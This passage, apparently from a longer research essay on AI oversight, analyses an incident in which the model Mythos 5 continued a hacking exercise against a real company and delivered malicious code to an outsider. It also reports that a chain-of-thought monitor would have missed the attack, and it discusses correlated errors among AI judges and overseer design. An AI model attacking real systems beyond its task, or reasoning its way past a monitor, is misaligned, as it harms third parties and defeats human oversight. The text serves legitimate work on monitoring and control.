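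Another possibility is that Mythos 5 simply continued what it had started. The edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps, alongside the clarifications that weighed against it. Anthropic found signs of such momentum in its own incidents. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder about the limits of the task was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. But momentum cannot fully explain the behaviour. In 100 new scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues created, which began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went on to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs.

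The attack rate in the replays also did not measure how severe the attacks were. The investigators counted a replay as a continued attack if Mythos 5 completed a harmful action, attempted one or only prepared for one. Nearly every replay was already in that category, so the clarifications could have made the attacks milder without lowering the rate.

A mistaken belief about permission remains a good explanation of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents, even after replays. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic replayed the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

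Good behaviour also needs explaining. In the 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. An overseer could not safely conclude from this that Anthropic had fixed the problem, because these newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a fix or this suspicion explains the improvement. When Mythos 5 held back, its usual reason was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account, rather than that the attack would be wrong.

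### Who investigated, and what the models contributed

Six AISI researchers investigated this incident, which occurred in AISI's own tests. They shared their findings with Anthropic, which made Mythos 5 and published a separate analysis. AISI also gave transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, to review separately. The researchers designed the experiments and weighed the explanations, while Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment and classified the results. The case therefore shows people doing abduction with a model's help, and does not test a model as an overseer. Opus 5 was also one of the models under investigation and comes from the same company as Mythos 5, so it may share some of Mythos 5's blind spots.

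Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought after the event, on the company's own incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack in that set, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

Models did better when they saw the evidence without the agent's interpretation of it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received from its commands, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. The original had clearly recognised the result as a sign of the real internet for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic asked the copies whether each result looked real, while the original had to raise the question itself. But it suggests that an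 overseer should judge the evidence before it reads the agent's account. The AISI investigators took this precaution when they had Opus 5 assess the evidence about the maintainer. They gave it the agent's commands and the results without the agent's reasoning, and asked how much more likely each result would be if the maintainer were connected to the exercise than if not.

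## Whether an overseer should reason as people do

An overseer that can't see an agent's reasoning can't copy mistakes from it, but may still make the same mistakes if the two models reason alike. Likewise, an overseer that reasons as people do may miss what people miss, but people may find it hard to check one that reasons very differently.

### The case for each

Psychologists have spent decades recording errors in human reasoning. If an overseer reasoned as people do, the company using it would know from research on belief bias to double-check its believable conclusions. Nobody has a comparable record of a new model's errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that people don't catch by reviewing outputs.

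However, people can know about a bias and still miss it in a particular case. Most people accepted the invalid argument about cigarettes, so if an overseer made the same mistake, most human reviewers would probably approve it. Human-like errors may therefore be harder to spot, even though they are easier to plan for.

A better argument for human-like reasoning comes from the collider studies, in which people allowed for unmentioned causes more than most models did. Dettki and colleagues warn that models' strict reliance on the stated causes may fail in real situations, where some uncertainty is often unavoidable.

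Dettki and colleagues also make the opposite case, that models could complement people where human biases are unwanted. For example, most models treated independent causes as independent, while people did not. They propose studying people and models in tandem but did not test any such pairs.

These two arguments partly concern the same habit. Much of the weak explaining away that looks like a bias could come from allowing for unmentioned causes. An overseer trained to explain away as strongly as possible might also lose that caution.

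### An illustrative example: the deleted log

Suppose an agent deletes a log, and the overseer's list contains two possible causes, sabotage and a scheduled clean-up. It checks and finds that no clean-up was scheduled. In this invented example, sabotage occurs in 1 per cent of episodes and has a strength of 0.8. The leak, b, is the probability that the log disappears for a reason not on the list, such as a full disk. Under the noisy-OR formula from the collider studies, Bayes' rule gives:

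P(sabotage | deletion) = 0.01 × [1 − 0.2 × (1 − b)] / {0.01 × [1 − 0.2 × (1 − b)] + 0.99 × b}

| Leak | Chance of deletion with sabotage | Chance of deletion without sabotage | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 85% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 80% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

If the leak is zero, sabotage is the only explanation left once the overseer has ruled out the clean-up, so its probability is 100 per cent even if only one agent in a million is a saboteur.

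Suppose the true leak is 0.01 and 10,000 episodes have no scheduled clean-up. The 100 episodes with sabotage produce about 80 deletions, and the other 9,900 produce 99. An overseer that treats its list as complete will report sabotage for all 179 deletions and be wrong about 99. An overseer that assumes a leak of 0.1 will put the probability of sabotage at 8 per cent for each deletion. If the company investigates only when the probability is above 10 per cent, it will miss all 80 deletions in the sabotage episodes.

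The students' answers in the collider studies implied a leak of 0.24, which would give only 3 per cent here. Copying people would therefore make this overseer far too ready to find innocent causes. The students were guessing about cities and religion, so their answers are not evidence of how often agents delete logs. Developers could estimate the leak from episodes in which they are confident there was no sabotage, but they would need about 3,000 such episodes without a single deletion to be 95 per cent confident that the leak is below 0.001.

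*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which someone gathers evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. How much they need depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing sabotage is nine times as bad as investigating an innocent agent, it makes sense to investigate whenever the probability of sabotage is above 10 per cent. But changing this threshold cannot help an overseer that gives every deletion a 100 per cent probability of being sabotage.

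### Errors that models share

A second overseer should help most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so researchers need a measure that allows for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

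Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model kept its accuracy but erred independently and chose evenly among the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both will be right on 64 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 per cent, so chance agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Zero would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean complete agreement.

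Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen 41 per cent.

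The judges may have favoured similar models only because they shared those models' mistakes. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it correct when another model gives it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason. Judges also underrated stronger models, because a judge will mark a right answer wrong if it believes a different one. An overseer that shares an agent's false belief may similarly find the agent's action reasonable.

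Shared errors also seem to increase with capability. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. In one of their datasets, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

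Both chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one option is a well-known trap, even models with nothing in common will choose it, and people may too. Such shared errors would be a problem for an overseer, but they would not show that the models reason alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for tempting options by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. On average, pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict.

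Shared errors make agreement between judges less informative. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers 400 times. Each was 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five much weaker open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.20.

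Faulty answer keys could explain part of this difference. Suppose that 5 per cent of the official answers are wrong, and that three judges are actually right 97 per cent of the time and err independently. They will appear 92 per cent accurate, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.59, because they will all be marked wrong on the same faulty items. If 3 per cent of the answers were wrong, judges with the same apparent accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 per cent of the official answers at random and found little effect, but they used weaker judges, whose real errors outnumber the faulty answers.

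One of the tasks in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) was abductive and used 1,000 items from the ART story test, each with 100 human answers. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.5 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 per cent for the best single model. Ten people were equivalent to about four independent judges, but this comparison favours people because the official answer was the one most people chose. Most people therefore could never be wrong about the same item, as all nine models could.

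### People and models judging together

Models' errors seem to resemble one another more than they resemble people's. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to identify synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people.

A person and a model working together still usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers. People working with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. It may exaggerate the loss, because choosing the better performer after seeing the results also favors the luckier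 one.

Whether combining people with an AI helps depends on which is stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an earlier analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Four studies tested people and models on tasks related to oversight. The last column shows how accurate a pair would be if it always chose the right answer when either member had it.

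| Study | People | Model | Together | With perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity* | 81% | 88% | 89% | – |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 50% | 69% | 69% | about 78% |
| Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 63% | 65% | no gain on average | 78% |
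| Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias* | 55% | 75% | 71% | – |

In the first three studies, people and the model answered separately, and a program chose between their answers, mostly by confidence. Recchia and colleagues had people talk to the model before answering.

The figures for perfect selection overstate the benefit of pairing people with a model. When Shi and colleagues' model was wrong, people were right 37 per cent of the time. If all the questions had two options, a coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time, and pairing it with the model would give 83 per cent under perfect selection, even though the coin would be useless as an overseer. Differences in errors help only if there is some way to tell whether to trust the person or the model.

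Jain and colleagues had such an indicator, the model's confidence, when they asked people and a Google DeepMind model to check facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people were right 71.3 per cent of the time, so passing those sentences to people improved the overall score. They chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences, which probably overstates the improvement slightly, but a range of other cut-offs also worked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared AI advisers that were all 66 per cent accurate and found that a person and an adviser together beat the better of the two more often when the adviser's confidence better indicated whether it was right.

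Confidence was no guide at all on Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, which is unfortunate because people and GPT-5-mini detected different things. In records of agents that might be sabotaging their work, people spotted signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A company could investigate whenever either flags an agent. If each catches 60 per cent of sabotage and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent agents, and their errors are independent, this policy would catch 84 per cent of sabotage but wrongly flag 19 per cent of innocent agents. If sabotage occurred in 1 per cent of episodes, more than 95 per cent of the investigations would be of innocent agents.

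What people see before they answer also matters. In Jain and colleagues' study, the combined score rose to 91.3 per cent when people saw the model's search results and quotations but not its verdict. Showing the verdict and its confidence made people rely on the model too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so a procedure that works for new reviewers may need changing later.

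### Remedies

Evidence is mixed on whether asking for rival explanations stops an overseer from settling on one too early. Shi and colleagues gave people up to three possible answers from a model, each with a reason, in random order. On questions the model got wrong, people answered 21 per cent correctly, compared with 37 per cent without help. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people seldom chose the right one. Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, found that reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall.

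These findings are compatible because the comparison groups differed. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the comparison group also talked to the model, whereas Shi and colleagues compared assisted people with people who had no help. Rival arguments may make people defer less to a model they are already consulting but still leave them less independent than they would have been alone. In Recchia and colleagues' study, rival arguments also made participants' probability estimates less accurate. For the deleted log, a list of rival explanations would help only if it included the real cause or reminded the overseer that the list might be incomplete.

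Less evidence supports stating the base rate. *DIAG* (2026) describes a small model that ignored a base rate. Machine A makes 60 per cent of a factory's items and machine B makes 40 per cent, with defect rates of 5 and 3 per cent respectively. The model put the probability that a defective item came from A at 5/8, which compares only the defect rates. The right answer is 5/7. If A made only 1 per cent of the items, the same shortcut would still give 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, when the right answer is 1.7 per cent.

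This is a single case, but people make similar errors. Lombrozo's students often ignored how common the diseases were until she told them how many aliens had both diseases. An overseer may therefore judge better if it is told that 80 of the last 179 deletions were sabotage than if it is told that 1 per cent of agents are saboteurs. The first figure already includes the leak, which an overseer might otherwise set to zero.

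A disconfirming test improves on both remedies because it provides new evidence. Suppose the overseer puts the probability of sabotage at 45 per cent and replays the episode with plenty of free disk space. If a saboteur would delete the log in 80 per cent of such replays and an innocent agent in 10 per cent, a deletion raises the probability to 87 per cent, and no deletion lowers it to 15. Instructions to look for disconfirming cases helped the reasoning models in *Failing to Falsify*, though one of the instructions hurt models without reasoning. Replays of the Mythos 5 attack also weakened an explanation that the transcript had seemed to support. Testing is therefore the most promising remedy, but the overseer must be able to rerun the agent.

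Using different models as overseers works only if they make different errors, and models from different developers can still make similar ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The study compared only six combinations of models, but the one whose errors least resembled those of the judge it replaced gained 10 points, while the one whose errors were most similar gained 3. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors with another type of automated judge, so even using a different kind of system may not be enough.

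The medical benchmark *ClinEdge* (2026) shows that a second opinion from another system can mislead. On 9 of its 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the seven systems tested chose the same wrong option. These cases were unusual, so agreement between systems may be stronger evidence of a correct answer on ordinary ones.

Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose models without an answer key. A compression program needs less space to store two models' answers together when the models write in similar patterns. The pairs of models that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. The measure predicts only a small part of the variation, though, so developers would do better to compare models' errors directly on cases with known answers.

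Adding weaker models for variety can make a panel less accurate. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of 11 frontier and open-weight judges had an effective number of judges nearly three times that of the panel of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. But on the same 400 pairs, its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 for the smaller panel. Variety may also help when models discuss their answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

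### Why a chain of thought is not a uniform remedy

Step-by-step reasoning can help an overseer that would otherwise lose track of facts or skip a calculation. This probably explains why it helped Qwen 3 in the long DeReLab conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on collider problems. It doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken assumption, because every later step may depend on that assumption. Some older models even seemed to abandon sensible default inferences when reasoning step by step.

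In the log example, an overseer that assumes a leak of zero can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still conclude that sabotage is certain. A chain of thought might make that assumption more likely, since it lowered Flash-Lite's fitted leak on the collider problems. A similar drop here would make an overseer quicker to accuse an agent.

Step-by-step reasoning can also make a panel's errors more alike. When Kohli asked the nine models for a chain of thought on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the accuracy of their majority answer fell from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent. Kohli attributes this to the models reasoning in similar ways that lead them to the same mistakes. A developer who adds a chain of thought to several overseers should therefore check each one's accuracy and whether they still disagree when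 one of them is wrong.
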